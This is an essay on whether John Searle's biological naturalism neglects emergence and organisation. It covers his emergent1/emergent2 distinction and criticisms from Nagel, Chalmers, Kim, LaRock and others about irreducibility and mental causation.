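# Does Searle's biological naturalism neglect emergence and organisation? The criticisms and his replies

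## What did Searle claim, and what do his critics say is missing?

Biological naturalism is a theory of the relation between the mind and the brain that the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) put forward in 1980 and defended over the following decades. Searle argued that consciousness is a biological phenomenon in the same sense as digestion or cell division, that brains produce it, and that neurobiology has to find out how. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists object that this ties the mind too closely to one kind of material. They argue that a complex system can have properties that none of its parts has, and that whether it has a mind depends on how the parts work together, whatever they are made of. This objection covers at least four separate complaints, some of which are incompatible with each other.

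### Two theses about the brain

In *The Problem of Consciousness*, Searle defines consciousness as the states of feeling or awareness that begin when a person wakes from a dreamless sleep and last until that person falls asleep again, goes into a coma or dies. The definition is deliberately broad, so it includes the feel of a shirt collar the wearer is paying no attention to, and hearing a sound, which requires no thought about oneself. Searle holds that subjectivity sets these states apart from everything else in biology. It feels like something to lecture to a large audience, for example, but not to be a stone.

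Searle's solution to the mind-body problem consists of two theses. The causal thesis is that lower-level processes in the brain, chiefly the firing of neurons, cause conscious states. The other is that these states are higher-level features of the brain itself. Searle (2008), in *Why I am not a property dualist*, states both theses for mental phenomena in general, so they apply to beliefs and desires as well as sensations. Beliefs and desires have what philosophers call intentionality, which means they are about something, as a belief might be about the weather.

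In *Consciousness & the Philosophers*, Searle (1997) illustrates the causal thesis with a man who hits his thumb with a hammer. A sequence of events runs from receptors in the thumb through the nervous system to the brain, probably to the thalamus and the somatosensory cortex among other regions, and causes a pain, which makes him cry out. Searle thought that science had already established that this causal link exists but had hardly begun to explain it. He allowed that the working unit might be a column or a whole array of neurons instead of the single cell, and that an explanation might need a revolution in neurobiology. But he argued that not knowing how the brain produces consciousness was no reason to doubt that it does. People had once found it impossible that chemistry could account for life, and that impression faded as the explanations arrived.

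Searle's thesis that conscious states are features of the brain is meant to keep his causal thesis from implying that the brain and consciousness are two separate things. We usually speak of causes where one thing produces another, as fire produces smoke, so a reader might picture consciousness as something the neurons give off. Searle compares it instead to the liquidity of water, the transparency of glass and the solidity of a table. The behaviour of the molecules causes the water to be liquid, but the liquidity is a state of the water as a whole, not something added to it. Nobody can pick out one wet molecule, and in the same way, Searle says, nobody can point to one neuron and say that it is thinking about a grandmother. He admits that the comparisons are imperfect and uses them only to show that there is no contradiction in saying that the parts of a system cause a feature of the whole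 system.

Closer to Truth's *Searle's Biological Naturalism* gives Searle's reasons for the name. He called the view "biological" because he held that the biological level is the right one at which to explain why consciousness exists at all. He called it "naturalism" because he saw consciousness as already part of nature, like photosynthesis and digestion, with no need to be redefined to count as natural. Searle did not think that only brains can be conscious, and neither thesis implies it.

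### Between dualism and materialism

Searle set these theses against the two traditions that have dominated the subject, dualism and materialism. Dualists hold that the mental and the physical are fundamentally different. Substance dualists, most famously Descartes, hold that the mind and the body are different things. Property dualists hold that a single thing, a person or a brain, has both physical and non-physical properties. Materialists hold that everything is physical, and during the twentieth century they tried repeatedly to say what mental states are in non-mental terms. Behaviourists proposed that a mental state is a disposition to behave in certain ways, and identity theorists that it is a state of the brain.

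Searle thought that all materialist analyses of the mind failed for the same reason, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel set out in his 1993 review of Searle's book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* for The New York Review of Books. These analyses describe behaviour, causal structure or physiology from the outside. A being could fit the whole description and still have no experience, so the analysis leaves out what it was meant to explain.

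Philosophers who argue this way usually end up as dualists, but Searle refused to. He thought dualists and physicalists share a mistake, which he called conceptual dualism. *Making Sense of Biological Naturalism* (Hodges, 2013) describes it as the assumption that "mental" and "physical" exclude each other, so that a mental state cannot in that same respect be physical. Without this assumption, Searle argued, a pain can be mental and therefore biological, and therefore physical. Hodges also shows that Searle agreed with physicalists that the universe consists entirely of particles in fields of force. He and the property dualists both accepted that there are mental phenomena that cannot be reduced to anything else, but he denied that this makes them something over and above the brain. Readers have found this unusual combination of views hard to classify. Some call Searle a property dualist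 despite his protests, and others call him an identity theorist.

### Functionalism, organisation and emergence

Functionalism was the most influential form of materialism in Searle's lifetime, and it lies behind much of the criticism of him. Functionalists define mental states by what they do, much as we define clocks. Anything built to keep and show the time is a clock, whether it consists of brass wheels, a quartz crystal and a battery, or a tank of dripping water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), what makes a state a pain or a belief is its role in the system it belongs to: what causes it, how it affects other mental states, and what behaviour it leads to. Roughly, pain is whatever state tends to be caused by bodily injury and to cause distress, a wish to be rid of it, and wincing or moaning. In human beings, some kind of nerve activity may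 play that role. If a state of silicon plays it in a Martian, then the Martian is in pain too.

This last consequence was a large part of the theory's appeal. If pain is a particular type of human brain state, a creature with a different kind of brain cannot feel pain, however similar its behaviour and internal workings are to ours. Functionalism avoids that result. It also fitted the rise of the computer, since one program can run on many kinds of machine. Computational functionalists hold that computational roles define mental states. Searle called the extreme version "strong AI". On this view, the mind is a program and the brain is the computer that happens to run it. He attacked it with his best-known argument, the Chinese room.

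Searle and the functionalist can agree about every physical event when the hammer hits the thumb and still disagree about the pain. Searle says that the neural events cause the pain, which is an unpleasant subjective experience. For the functionalist, as Searle points out, the pain is the state that plays the right role, not something the neural events cause. So if an engineer replaced the neurons with other parts that played the same role, a functionalist would conclude that the pain remained. Searle would consider that an open question, whose answer depends on whether the new parts had the brain's causal powers, his name for whatever in the brain is able to produce consciousness and intentionality.

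Three further terms are central to the dispute, and the participants use them loosely. The *organisation* of a system is the way its parts are arranged and act on one another. Its *functional organisation* is more abstract: the pattern of causes and effects that leads from its inputs through its internal states to its outputs. We can describe that pattern without saying what the system is made of. A brass clock and a steel clock may share it, and functionalists think a brain and a computer may too. The *substrate* is whatever consciousness is supposed to depend on. Often the word means the material, such as carbon compounds or silicon. But a writer may also mean the physical activity in the material, or even the organisation, so two people who both say that "the substrate matters" may be making different claims.

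Under the working definition in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence*, an emergent property is a new property that a system acquires when it reaches a certain level of complexity. It exists only as long as the system does and differs from the properties of the parts. A tornado, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, has its own shape and behaviour, but these depend on what its components are doing. Philosophers and scientists have used the term *emergence* in several senses since the English writer G. H. Lewes coined it in 1875. In the weaker senses, the interactions of the parts fully explain the new property, however surprising it may look, while in the stronger ones the whole has powers that no account of those interactions could explain. The claim that consciousness "emerges from the brain" is therefore ambiguous unless the sense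 is specified. Searle himself drew a distinction of this kind, between what he called emergent1 and emergent2 features.

### Four criticisms

Searle described consciousness as emergent, though the dispute is often summarised as a complaint that he *ignores emergence*, looking at the neurons while his critics look at the system, and so misses what the system adds. In a passage that Nagel quotes in The New York Review of Books, Searle calls consciousness a "higher-level or emergent property of the brain", in a sense that he thought harmless. The Independent's *BOOK REVIEW / Quantum leaps* also presents emergence as part of his position. The complaint is therefore tenable only if critics specify a particular kind of emergence that he left out.

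Other critics accept that Searle treats consciousness as emergent but argue that his account of emergence is incoherent. In his review, Nagel shares Searle's opinion of materialism and thinks he has taken the first step on the right path, but doubts his comparison of consciousness with the liquidity of water. Nagel argues that learning how the molecules roll around on one another shows us why water must be liquid, whereas no amount of information about neurons shows us why there must be an experience. He also asks what Searle can mean by calling consciousness physical, since physical things are objective, open in principle to any observer, and Searle insists that consciousness is not objective in that sense. Nagel suspects that the word "physical" serves to disguise a form of dualism. *Searle, Materialism, and the Mind-Body Problem* reaches a similar verdict on *The Rediscovery of the Mind*,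 finding its theory either incoherent or close to the property dualism that Searle disowned. *From Biological Naturalism to Emergent Subject Dualism* (2013) classes the theory as one of weak emergence and objects that weak emergence cannot explain the unity of a conscious subject.

Other critics say that Searle *overlooks what the organisation of a whole system can produce*. David Chalmers is the clearest case. In a passage that Searle quotes and attacks, Chalmers says that silicon chips, the population of China, or beer cans and ping-pong balls would all serve equally well: "As long as the functional organization is right, conscious experience will be determined." Unlike ordinary functionalists, Chalmers denies that consciousness is itself a functional state. He claims only that it arises from functional organisation and always accompanies it. The systems reply to the Chinese room also appeals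 to the whole system. According to this reply, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains it, the man who follows rules for handling Chinese characters understands no Chinese, but he is part of a larger system that does.

Despite this criticism, Searle did take an interest in how the brain is organised. He attributes the variety of conscious life to different rates of firing in different neuronal architectures. Both sides can agree that disconnected neurons would not think. But Chalmers holds that the right functional organisation is *enough* for consciousness, whatever implements it, and Searle denies this.

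The remaining criticism is that Searle *looks only at the brain and not at the organism*. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made an early version of it in his response to Searle's 1980 article on the Chinese room. Fodor could see how a thought's causal connection to a tree might help to make it a thought about that tree, but not how its chemical composition would help. He suggested that intentionality depends on how an organism, or any other system, is connected to its surroundings. His point concerns what thoughts are about and leaves open what makes them conscious.

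Some critics agree with Searle that the mind is a biological phenomenon but argue that his account is not biological enough. Living things and their environments shape and define one another, they say, and much of what is distinctive about living systems lies in interactions that extend beyond the individual. A theory limited to what happens inside the skull would therefore be incomplete even as biology, and would have particular trouble with the social and cultural side of the mind.

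The four criticisms cannot all be right, because if Searle left emergence out of his theory, he cannot also have given an incoherent account of it. Chalmers and the biological critics disagree with each other at least as sharply as either disagrees with Searle. Chalmers would accept that beer cans in the right arrangement could have a mind, while the biological critics think even a living human brain cannot explain a mind by itself. No single defence answers every criticism. For example, quoting Searle's description of consciousness as emergent refutes the claim that he never mentioned emergence, but it does not answer Nagel's objection or settle whether organisation alone is enough for a mind.

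## Does Searle's theory leave out emergence?

Searle devotes part of a chapter of *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) to what it means to call consciousness emergent. He distinguishes two kinds of emergence, accepting one and rejecting the other. Critics can still ask whether the kind he accepts is enough.

### Emergent1 and emergent2

Searle begins with a system, S, that consists of elements a, b, c and so on. By a system he means, roughly, a collection of particles whose boundaries in space and time depend on causal relations. Raindrops, glaciers, babies and mountain ranges are all systems. Suppose S is a stone and its elements are molecules. The stone weighs ten pounds, but no molecule in it does. Searle calls the weight a system feature, meaning a feature of S that its elements do not have, or need not have.

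We can calculate some features of a system from the features and arrangement of its elements, sometimes with a few facts about its surroundings. For example, we get a stone's weight by adding up the weights of its molecules, and its shape from their positions. But to explain why the stone is solid, we also need to know how the molecules act on one another. Searle calls features that need this kind of explanation "causally emergent", or emergent1. His examples are solidity, liquidity and transparency.

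Searle illustrates this with water. In a glass of water the molecules roll around on one another, while in ice the same molecules form a lattice. The molecules' behaviour explains both why the water is liquid and what liquid water does, such as flow downhill. Similarly, Searle says that the movements of molecules in a lattice explain a solid object's powers to resist pressure and keep other objects out. When lower-level causes explain a feature and everything it does, Searle calls this a causal reduction, and he thinks that every emergent1 feature allows one.

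An emergent2 feature would be emergent1, but it would also have causal powers that the interactions of a, b and c could not explain. If liquidity were emergent2, it might make water do things that even a complete account of its molecules could not explain. Searle thinks a naive picture lies behind this idea, in which the neurons squirt out consciousness and it then "has a life of its own".

Searle classes consciousness as emergent1. A map of every neuron's position and physical structure would not be enough to deduce that a brain was conscious, because it would leave out how the neurons affect one another. He believes an account of those effects would explain why consciousness exists. He also infers that two brains alike down to the last molecule would have the same mental life. The reverse does not follow, since different neural causes might produce the same mental state.

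Searle's case against emergent2 is very short. He cannot think of an example, and he says that such a feature would violate "even the weakest principle of the transitivity of causation". He presumably means that neurons cause, through consciousness, everything that consciousness causes. For example, if neurons cause a feeling of thirst, and the thirst causes a hand to reach for a glass, then the neurons cause the reaching.

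The transitivity of causation rules out less than Searle suggests. Suppose that neurons in a certain arrangement cause thirst, and that the thirst then affects other neurons in a way nobody could work out from how neurons interact. The causal chain would still run from the first neurons to the hand, so transitivity would hold even though the thirst was emergent2. To exclude this case, Searle has to assume that the interactions of neurons explain all the effects of consciousness. He may be right, but that is a claim about what neuroscience will find, and no general principle about causation establishes it.

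LaRock and Jones (2019), in *How Subjects Can Emerge from Neurons*, make a related objection, though they overstate it. They claim that such principles would be true only if science were complete, when a principle can be true before anyone has confirmed it. But they also point out that neuroscience is far from explaining even basic perception in purely neuronal terms, which is a good reason not to treat the question as closed.

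### What the classical emergentists wanted

Emergent2 resembles an older idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes John Stuart Mill's claim that nobody could arrive at the action of a living body by adding up the separate actions of its ingredients. In the 1920s, philosophers now known as the British emergentists developed this idea. They wanted a position between the vitalists, some of whom explained life by a non-material component, and the mechanists, who thought that physics and chemistry would explain it.

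Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, defined the idea precisely. For him, a characteristic property shared by all wholes made of parts A, B and C in a relation R is emergent if nobody could deduce it, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation and in wholes of other kinds. The behaviour of a clock is not emergent, because someone who had never seen a clock could predict it from a description of its construction and general laws about springs and rigid bodies learned from other things. The properties of silver chloride seemed to be emergent. As far as Broad knew, a chemist could study silver, chlorine and all their other compounds and still have to examine a sample of silver chloride to find out its properties.

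Broad thought that silver and chlorine, combined in the right way, always produce the properties of silver chloride. Searle likewise holds that molecule-for-molecule duplicate brains must have the same experiences. But Broad thought that the law connecting the parts with the whole might be basic and not follow from any more general law.

By Searle's definition, a clock's timekeeping looks like an emergent1 feature, because no wheel or spring keeps time alone and we can't explain why the clock does without knowing how its parts push on one another. Yet Broad used the clock as his model of something that is not emergent. Much of what Searle calls emergence is what Broad called mechanism, so a reader who knows the older literature could easily conclude that Searle had left emergence out.

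Other emergentists cared more about causal powers. Crane (2001), in *The significance of emergence*, quotes C. Lloyd Morgan's view that physical events take a different course when life is present than they would without it. Crane thinks that new powers of this kind distinguish emergent properties. Novelty alone is not enough, because even a committed reductionist such as J. J. C. Smart accepted that a complex thing can do what a heap of its parts cannot. Crane's test is whether a list of the powers of an object's lower-level properties would leave out any of the object's powers. Searle says that consciousness adds no powers to those of the neurons and other neurobiological structures, so by Crane's test it is not emergent.

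Searle had some historical reason for caution. On the standard account, which Crane finds plausible, British emergentism declined because quantum mechanics explained how atoms bond, which deprived the emergentists of their best examples. (*The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism* disputes that history.) Broad had used the properties of chemical substances to illustrate the ambitious kind of emergence, but by 1992 a philosopher could use them to illustrate the harmless kind.

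Physics may not explain consciousness as it explained chemistry, however. Broad left open whether chemical and living things had emergent behaviour, but he was certain that qualities such as colour and heat, as we perceive them, were emergent. He thought we could never deduce from laws about moving particles alone that a certain arrangement of particles looks red to someone. We would need additional "trans-physical" laws, at least one for each irreducible kind of sensory quality.

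Searle's theory does not clearly exclude such laws. In *Consciousness*, Searle (2000) lists among the unsolved problems what principles govern how firing neurons bring about subjective states, how those principles relate to known biology, and whether we need revolutionary new concepts to state them. If the principles turned out to be basic laws that applied only to brains, consciousness would be emergent in Broad's sense, because nobody could deduce it from the behaviour of neurons elsewhere. It might still have no causal powers beyond those of the neurons, in which case it would not be emergent2. Searle would have to say whether relying on such laws still counted as explaining consciousness by "causal interactions", because his definition of emergent1 does not settle that.

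### Which interactions produce consciousness?

Critics could more fairly complain that Searle says too little about how emergence works in the brain than that he ignores it. He can explain why a pot of water is boiling by saying that someone put it on a lit stove, or by saying that the molecules are moving so fast that their pressure equals that of the air outside. For the brain, he offers only varying rates of neuron firing, and he admits that we do not know "the detail" of how these cause consciousness.

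Some of Searle's own evidence shows how much this leaves out. He discusses patients of the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield who had petit mal epilepsy. During seizures, one patient kept playing the piano skilfully, another walked home through busy streets, and a third kept driving, though he sometimes went through red lights. Searle thinks they were totally unconscious, and he argues from these cases that consciousness makes behaviour more flexible and creative. But the patients' neurons must still have been interacting in complicated and well-organised ways. So if consciousness emerges from neuronal interactions, only some interactions produce it, and Searle cannot say what distinguishes them.

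Searle could reply that this is a job for neurobiologists. A philosopher who says that a disease has a physical cause does not have to identify the germ. In *Non-Reductive and Non-Eliminative Physicalism?*, Dallas Willard doubts that only details are missing. He shares Nagel's doubt about the comparison with water and argues that there is "no story at all" about how neurons produce experience, only rough correlations between the two. McGinn says much the same in *Searle on Mind and Brain*. Searle is right that ignorance of the mechanism is no reason to doubt that there is one. But without knowing the mechanism, it is hard to be as confident as he is that consciousness is emergent1 and not emergent2, since that is a prediction about what the eventual explanation will look like.

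Arias Domínguez (2024) finds a further gap in *El embrollo causal del naturalismo biológico* ("The causal muddle of biological naturalism"). Searle explains consciousness by causal interactions between elements of the brain, such as one neuron acting on another. But his theory also needs a relation upwards, from the neurons to the conscious state they produce at that same moment. Searle calls this relation causal too, and Arias Domínguez argues that it cannot be. On the usual view in the philosophy of science, causes and effects are events or processes, whereas solidity is a property of an object. A complete catalogue of what the molecules in a solid do to one another would not include solidity.

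Arias Domínguez does not deny that there are emergent properties, only that the parts of a system *cause* them, and he notes that Broad and Morgan also denied that the parts cause them. His argument depends on the usual view of causation, which he admits he has not fully defended. If he is right, Searle could still hold that consciousness is a feature of the whole brain, but he would need another account of how the neurons are responsible for it. For solidity, Arias Domínguez reports one suggestion, that the molecules constitute it. Searle could not make that change and keep his causal thesis as he states it.

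### Calls for a stronger emergence

Some critics think that no account of neuronal interactions could be enough, because experience is unified. Searle describes this unity himself. When someone with a toothache looks at a couch and a vase of roses, the experiences of the pain, the couch and the roses are parts of a single conscious event, not three separate experiences that happen to coincide.

In *From Biological Naturalism to Emergent Subject Dualism*, Eric LaRock raises this objection about both the objects we perceive and the subject who perceives them. To fill the gap, he proposes a stronger kind of emergence, "emergent subject dualism". His later article with Mostyn Jones sets out the problem in detail. Different areas of the visual system deal with different features of an object. Damage to one area takes away colour vision, and damage to another the perception of motion. The areas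 also work up to eighty milliseconds apart. Yet we see one coloured, moving thing. We also combine the senses. Someone who hears waves crash against rocks while watching a star fall has both experiences as one subject.

LaRock and Jones argue that if each feature emerges from its own brain area, nothing in Searle's theory brings them together. An animal might hear a predator's roar and see where the predator was without connecting the two, so it would not survive for long. They propose that a single subject emerges from the neurons, acts back on them and binds the features into whole objects. This subject would have causal powers that the neurons lack, so it would be emergent2. They place its "seat" in the brain's electromagnetic field, which extends continuously across separate neurons, though they do not identify the subject with the field that physics describes.

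The philosopher William Hasker also argues from the unity of consciousness. According to Closer To Truth's *Hasker's Unified Experience, Conscious Self, Causal Mind Requires a Brain-Generated Nonphysical Substance*, he holds that suitably organised matter generates a new individual, a mind or soul that depends on the brain but has causal powers of its own. Vaghela (2021) argues in *A Priori Problems with the Metaphysical and Causal Reduction of Consciousness*, without appealing to unity, that nothing can be truly irreducible unless it has new powers.

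The argument from unity is less damaging than LaRock and Jones believe. Searle allowed that conscious experience might extend over very large portions of the brain, and he never said that each feature of an experience emerges from its own patch alone. An emergent1 feature depends by definition on how the parts of a system interact, so he can say that a unified experience emerges from the interactions between the visual areas, or between vision and hearing. He cannot say which interactions these are. LaRock and Jones claim that none of the usual candidates, such as neurons firing in synchrony, explains the unity, but a failure to find the mechanism so far does not show that only a new kind of subject could explain it.

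LaRock and Jones's evidence doesn't favour the stronger kind of emergence either. They cite Warnaby and colleagues, who found that the anaesthetic propofol consistently suppressed part of the insula, a region of the cortex, after people stopped responding. LaRock and Jones suggest that the drug shuts a gate through which the subject receives information from the senses. Searle could say instead that it disrupts the interactions from which a unified experience emerges. LaRock and Jones also cite findings that the brain's electromagnetic field influences the neurons that generate it, but this is one physical thing affecting another, and Searle could count it among the lower-level causes. To support emergent2, they would need evidence that the subject does something that the neurons and their field together could not.

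## Can consciousness be emergent as liquidity is and still be irreducible?

Searle says that consciousness emerges from neurons as liquidity emerges from molecules, but that consciousness, unlike liquidity, is irreducible. Many critics think these claims are incompatible. Searle's defence depends on separating causal reduction, which he thinks every emergent1 feature allows, from ontological reduction. An ontological reduction shows that a feature is nothing but the lower-level things that explain it, as the heat of a gas is nothing but the motion of its molecules. He admits that causal reductions have usually led to ontological ones in the history of science, but he thinks consciousness is a harmless exception.

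### From molecules to water, from neurons to pain

In The New York Review of Books, Nagel calls it empirically evident that conscious states are the necessary consequences of neuronal activity. His objection is that no information about neurons shows us why there must be an experience.

In *Searle and Subjectivity*, William Robinson (2004) turns this complaint into an explicit argument. Water flows out of a tipped jug, leaks through holes and spreads into puddles. This behaviour follows from the laws of physics, the properties of H2O molecules between 0 and 100 degrees Celsius, and the fact that water consists of such molecules. So we understand why water has to be liquid at those temperatures. But no science has principles that, together with a description of some neurons, entail that somebody is in pain, and nobody has any idea what such a science would look like. We can only record that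 certain neural events and certain pains occur together. Robinson concludes that we have no reason to believe that pain is related to neurons as liquidity is related to molecules.

This is weaker than saying that the comparison is false, but it is still a problem for Searle, who asserts the comparison and needs it. Without it, he would be unable, like the dualists, to say how pains are related to the rest of the material world.

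Searle replies that even if neurons did make pain necessary, the limits of our imagination would keep us from seeing it. We can picture how the behaviour of molecules makes the liquidity of water necessary because we picture both from the outside. We can't do this with a pain, because when we are in pain there is no distinction between the observation and the thing observed. To picture how our own consciousness depends on our neurons, we would have to get outside our consciousness, which nobody can do.

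Nagel agrees with this diagnosis, but thinks it means that we do not really understand the claim that mental states are states of the brain. Robinson rejects the diagnosis. He points out that we do not observe H2O molecules or neural events, and that physicists explain the behaviour of protons by quarks although they can observe neither. To understand how one thing necessitates another, we need to know what both things are. We know what pains are and quite a lot about neural events, yet we cannot tell even a fanciful story about how neural events produce pains. Searle could say that we know pains directly and neural events only indirectly, but he would have to explain why that difference prevents us from understanding the connection, which he does not do.

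Robinson is right that the reply fails, though his conclusion needs some qualification. People can know what two things are without knowing enough to connect them. Nineteenth-century biologists knew a good deal about cells and heredity long before anyone could explain one by the other. Searle also has good evidence that brain processes cause consciousness, and it does not depend on seeing any necessity. A general anaesthetic or a blow to the head removes consciousness, and it returns when certain brain processes start again. But a property dualist would expect the same, so this evidence cannot show that brain processes cause consciousness in the way that molecules cause liquidity.

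### A physical copy of our world without consciousness

Chalmers draws a stronger conclusion from the same gap. In a May 1997 exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books, he argues that the exact distribution of particles, fields and forces in space and time is logically consistent with there being no consciousness. He concludes that the presence of consciousness must be a further, non-physical fact.

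Searle had dismissed this argument by saying that the physical structure of the world is equally consistent with adding flying pigs, yet nobody infers from this that flying is non-physical. Chalmers replied that Searle had the argument backwards. To show that flying is non-physical, one would need a world physically identical to ours in which nothing flies, and such a world is self-contradictory. The example fails even on Searle's terms, because a world with flying pigs has extra matter hovering above the ground and so is not physically identical to ours.

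In his answer to Chalmers, Searle granted that we can imagine a world with the same physical features as ours and no consciousness, but only by imagining different laws of nature. In our world, he argued, physics and biology cause consciousness. Given the facts of nature "including the laws", he wrote, we can derive that this brain must be conscious, just as we can derive that this pig cannot fly. He also accused Chalmers of assuming his conclusion, because if consciousness is a physical feature of brains, a world without it differs physically from ours.

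Chalmers responded on his website that his argument assumes nothing about whether consciousness is physical. He stipulates only that the two worlds share all the facts and laws of microphysics. We could derive the positions of pigs, the shapes of rocks and the workings of digestion from these alone. To derive anything about consciousness, we would have to add "bridging laws" that connect physical processes with experiences. Chalmers says that Searle can derive consciousness only because he has quietly included such laws among the laws of nature, and that including them is what a property dualist does.

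Chalmers has the stronger argument here, because Searle never says how consciousness could follow from microphysics without the extra laws. A materialist might reply that pain is a certain brain state, as water is H2O, and that a world with the brain state but no pain is impossible even though we can describe it without contradiction. Searle has given up that defence. David Sosa (2001) observes in *Slouching Towards Dualism* that Searle rejected the identity theory partly because he found it "easy to imagine" a being with brain states like ours and no pains. On Sosa's reading, it is a contingent fact that our brain states cause pain. Searle could still accept the bridging laws and deny that they make consciousness non-physical, but he would have to explain why something irreducible counts as physical.

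### Is irreducibility only a matter of definition?

Searle's explanation in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* starts from the reduction of heat. Physicists discovered that moving molecules cause the warmth people feel when they touch certain objects, and everyone then redefined heat as the motion of the molecules. The feeling did not disappear, but it was no longer part of what "heat" meant. Searle says that scientists "carve off" the surface appearance and keep the cause.

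Pain has the same structure. There are physical facts about the thalamus and other brain regions, and there is the unpleasant feeling they cause. We could redefine "pain" as the activity in the thalamus and leave out the feeling, but Searle thinks this would be pointless, since the feeling is what we wanted to understand. With heat, we are interested in what lies behind the appearance, but with consciousness "the appearance is the reality". He concludes that the irreducibility of consciousness is "a trivial consequence of the pragmatics of our definitional practice" and has no deep implications for science.

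Sosa objects that perhaps nobody ever carved anything off heat. People may always have meant by "heat" whatever normally causes the feeling of warmth, and physicists found out what that was. Either way, he argues, the feeling of warmth remains unreduced, and a dualist will add it to the list of things physics leaves out.

Searle also compares consciousness with digestion, and Sosa thinks this is a better test because how digestion feels was never part of what anyone meant by the word. Once a biologist has described the chemical processes, there is nothing more to digestion. We don't need to choose a definition that sets aside its appearance, because no appearance is left over. If consciousness were like digestion, the same would be true of it.

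Sosa's best point is that redefining the word "consciousness" doesn't change consciousness itself. Searle usually insists that experiences exist whatever anybody says about them, so it is odd for him to hold that their irreducibility depends on our interests. Arias Domínguez similarly complains that Searle set out to explain irreducibility by what consciousness is but ended up explaining it by our practices of inquiry.

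Elsewhere Searle does explain irreducibility by the nature of consciousness. In his article on property dualism, which a Brazilian journal published in translation in 2014 as *Por que eu não sou um dualista de propriedades*, he says that consciousness has a "first-person ontology", meaning it exists only when a human or animal experiences it. Neurons and their firing exist whether or not anyone experiences them. A complete description of the brain's objective features would therefore not describe its subjective ones. This explanation is more convincing, but it makes irreducibility far from trivial, because it divides the brain's features into two kinds, and that division would remain however we defined our words.

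Searle's account of heat does at least show, as Nagel also observes in his review, that the reductions of heat and light succeeded because scientists set aside how heat feels and how light looks. Neuroscience's inability to reduce experience by the same method is therefore no special failure. But this doesn't tell us whether the experiences that were set aside are physical.

### What is left for the pain to do?

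The other main difficulty concerns what consciousness does. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised it against Searle in a 1995 article, whose authorised Portuguese version is *Causação Mental no “Naturalismo Biológico” de Searle* (2014).

Suppose a man hits his thumb with a hammer. A neural event, N, causes a pain, P, and he raises his arm to hold the thumb under a cold tap. Call this movement B. We would naturally say that P caused B, since he raised his arm because it hurt. But a neurobiologist could trace B back through the muscles and motor neurons to N without mentioning how anything felt. If N causes P and is also sufficient for B, it is unclear what P contributes.

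N and P might each be sufficient for B. The movement would then be overdetermined, like the death of a man hit by two bullets at once. That sometimes happens, but Kim finds it very peculiar to suppose that it happens whenever a mental state causes anything, and he asks why we would need to mention the mental cause at all. Alternatively, P might do nothing, which would make it *epiphenomenal*, an effect with no effects of its own. Searle cannot accept this, since he insists that he often drinks because he is thirsty.

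Searle might say instead that N is not sufficient for B without P. Then neurobiologists could never fully explain the movement of an arm in their own terms, and consciousness would have causal powers beyond those of the neurons, which would make it emergent2. The remaining possibility is that P is N, so there is only one cause. Materialists who identify pains with brain events can say this, but Searle says that P is ontologically irreducible, which seems to rule it out.

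According to Arias Domínguez, Searle answered Kim in 1995 by saying that the same system allows causal descriptions at different levels. Searle develops the idea in his article on property dualism with the example of a car engine. A piston's solidity has no causal powers beyond those of its molecules, but it still makes a difference, since a piston made of butter would not work. The molecules and the solidity are not rival causes of what the piston does, because they are the same system described in detail or as a whole. Searle thinks that the firing of neurons (N) and the pain (P) are related in the same way, so both descriptions explain why the arm goes up.

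In *Beyond Conceptual Dualism*, Giuseppe Vicari defends Searle against Kim's problem, which he presents as a conflict between three claims: mental properties differ from physical ones, physical events have only physical causes, and mental phenomena are causes. Vicari thinks Searle can escape the conflict by rejecting the assumption that nothing can be both mental and physical. If a pain is a physical state of the brain, it can move an arm without anything non-physical interfering.

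Kim foresaw this defence and thought it too easy. According to Kim, when Searle calls pain a biological feature of the brain, he means only that biological processes cause it. Searle still maintains that pain is irreducibly subjective. The same problem can therefore be stated without the word "physical". N, as a neurobiologist describes it, is enough to raise the arm, and this description leaves out P.

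An online essay, *Solving the Mind-Body Problem*, objects that in Searle's diagrams the arrows between levels run only upwards, from the small to the large. If the two levels are descriptions of one event, no downward arrow is needed, so the force of the objection depends on whether they are.

In *John Searle's Naturalism as a Hybrid (Property-Substance) Version of Naturalistic Psychophysical Dualism* (2019), Dmytro Sepetyi argues that the piston example works because the piston is nothing but a structured collection of molecules, so their powers are its powers. If pain likewise consisted in neural processes, it would do whatever they do, and Kim's question would have an answer. But this would be an ontological reduction of pain. If pain does not consist in neural processes, we have no reason to attribute their effects to it.

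Sepetyi also discusses a later version of Searle's answer, in which "conscious events" involve both neurobiology and consciousness. These events are certainly causes, but Sepetyi argues that this does not show that consciousness contributes to their effects, just as a red-haired athlete's ability to lift weights does not show that red hair has the power to lift them. The analogy is slightly unfair, since the athlete could dye his hair, whereas Searle thinks that nobody could have N without P under the actual laws of nature. Still, one thing can always accompany another without contributing to what it does, as a runner's shadow follows him on a sunny day without making him faster.

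Searle could also argue that N includes P from the start, since he writes that the neurobiology of the brain contains consciousness as a higher-level feature. Then N could be sufficient for B without making P redundant, just as a team can win without making its best player redundant. But Searle also says that N causes P, and an event cannot cause a part of itself. The cause of P would have to be the rest of N, and Kim could ask whether the rest of N was enough to raise the arm.

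So the answer about two levels succeeds only if P is N, which Searle denies. The philosopher Tárik de Athayde Prata reaches much the same conclusion in *Irredutibilidade ontológica versus identidade*. He argues that Searle's claims about causal powers lead Searle both to assert and to deny that consciousness is identical with brain processes.

### Can neurons cause a state that they are in?

Kim also doubts that N *causes* P at all. We normally expect a cause to work through some mechanism and to come before its effect, and we can often prevent the effect. None of this makes sense for the relation between the molecules in a glass of water and the water's liquidity at the same moment. Many philosophers therefore prefer to say that the higher-level feature *supervenes* on the lower level, meaning that the feature cannot differ unless the lower level does. Searle accepts the term but gives it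 a causal meaning, and Kim says it would be interesting to know why.

Arias Domínguez objects that causes and effects are events, not properties. He takes his picture of the world from the philosopher Mario Bunge, who holds that the world consists of things, which have properties and are in states, and that an event is a change of state. Arias Domínguez argues that if somebody could pause the universe, things would still have their properties, but there would be no causes or effects. Searle himself once defined causation as something making something else happen, and properties do not happen.

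Searle usually replies that his critics still assume the old opposition between mental and physical. This reply does not answer the objection, because the objection does not use those categories and also applies to the solidity of ice.

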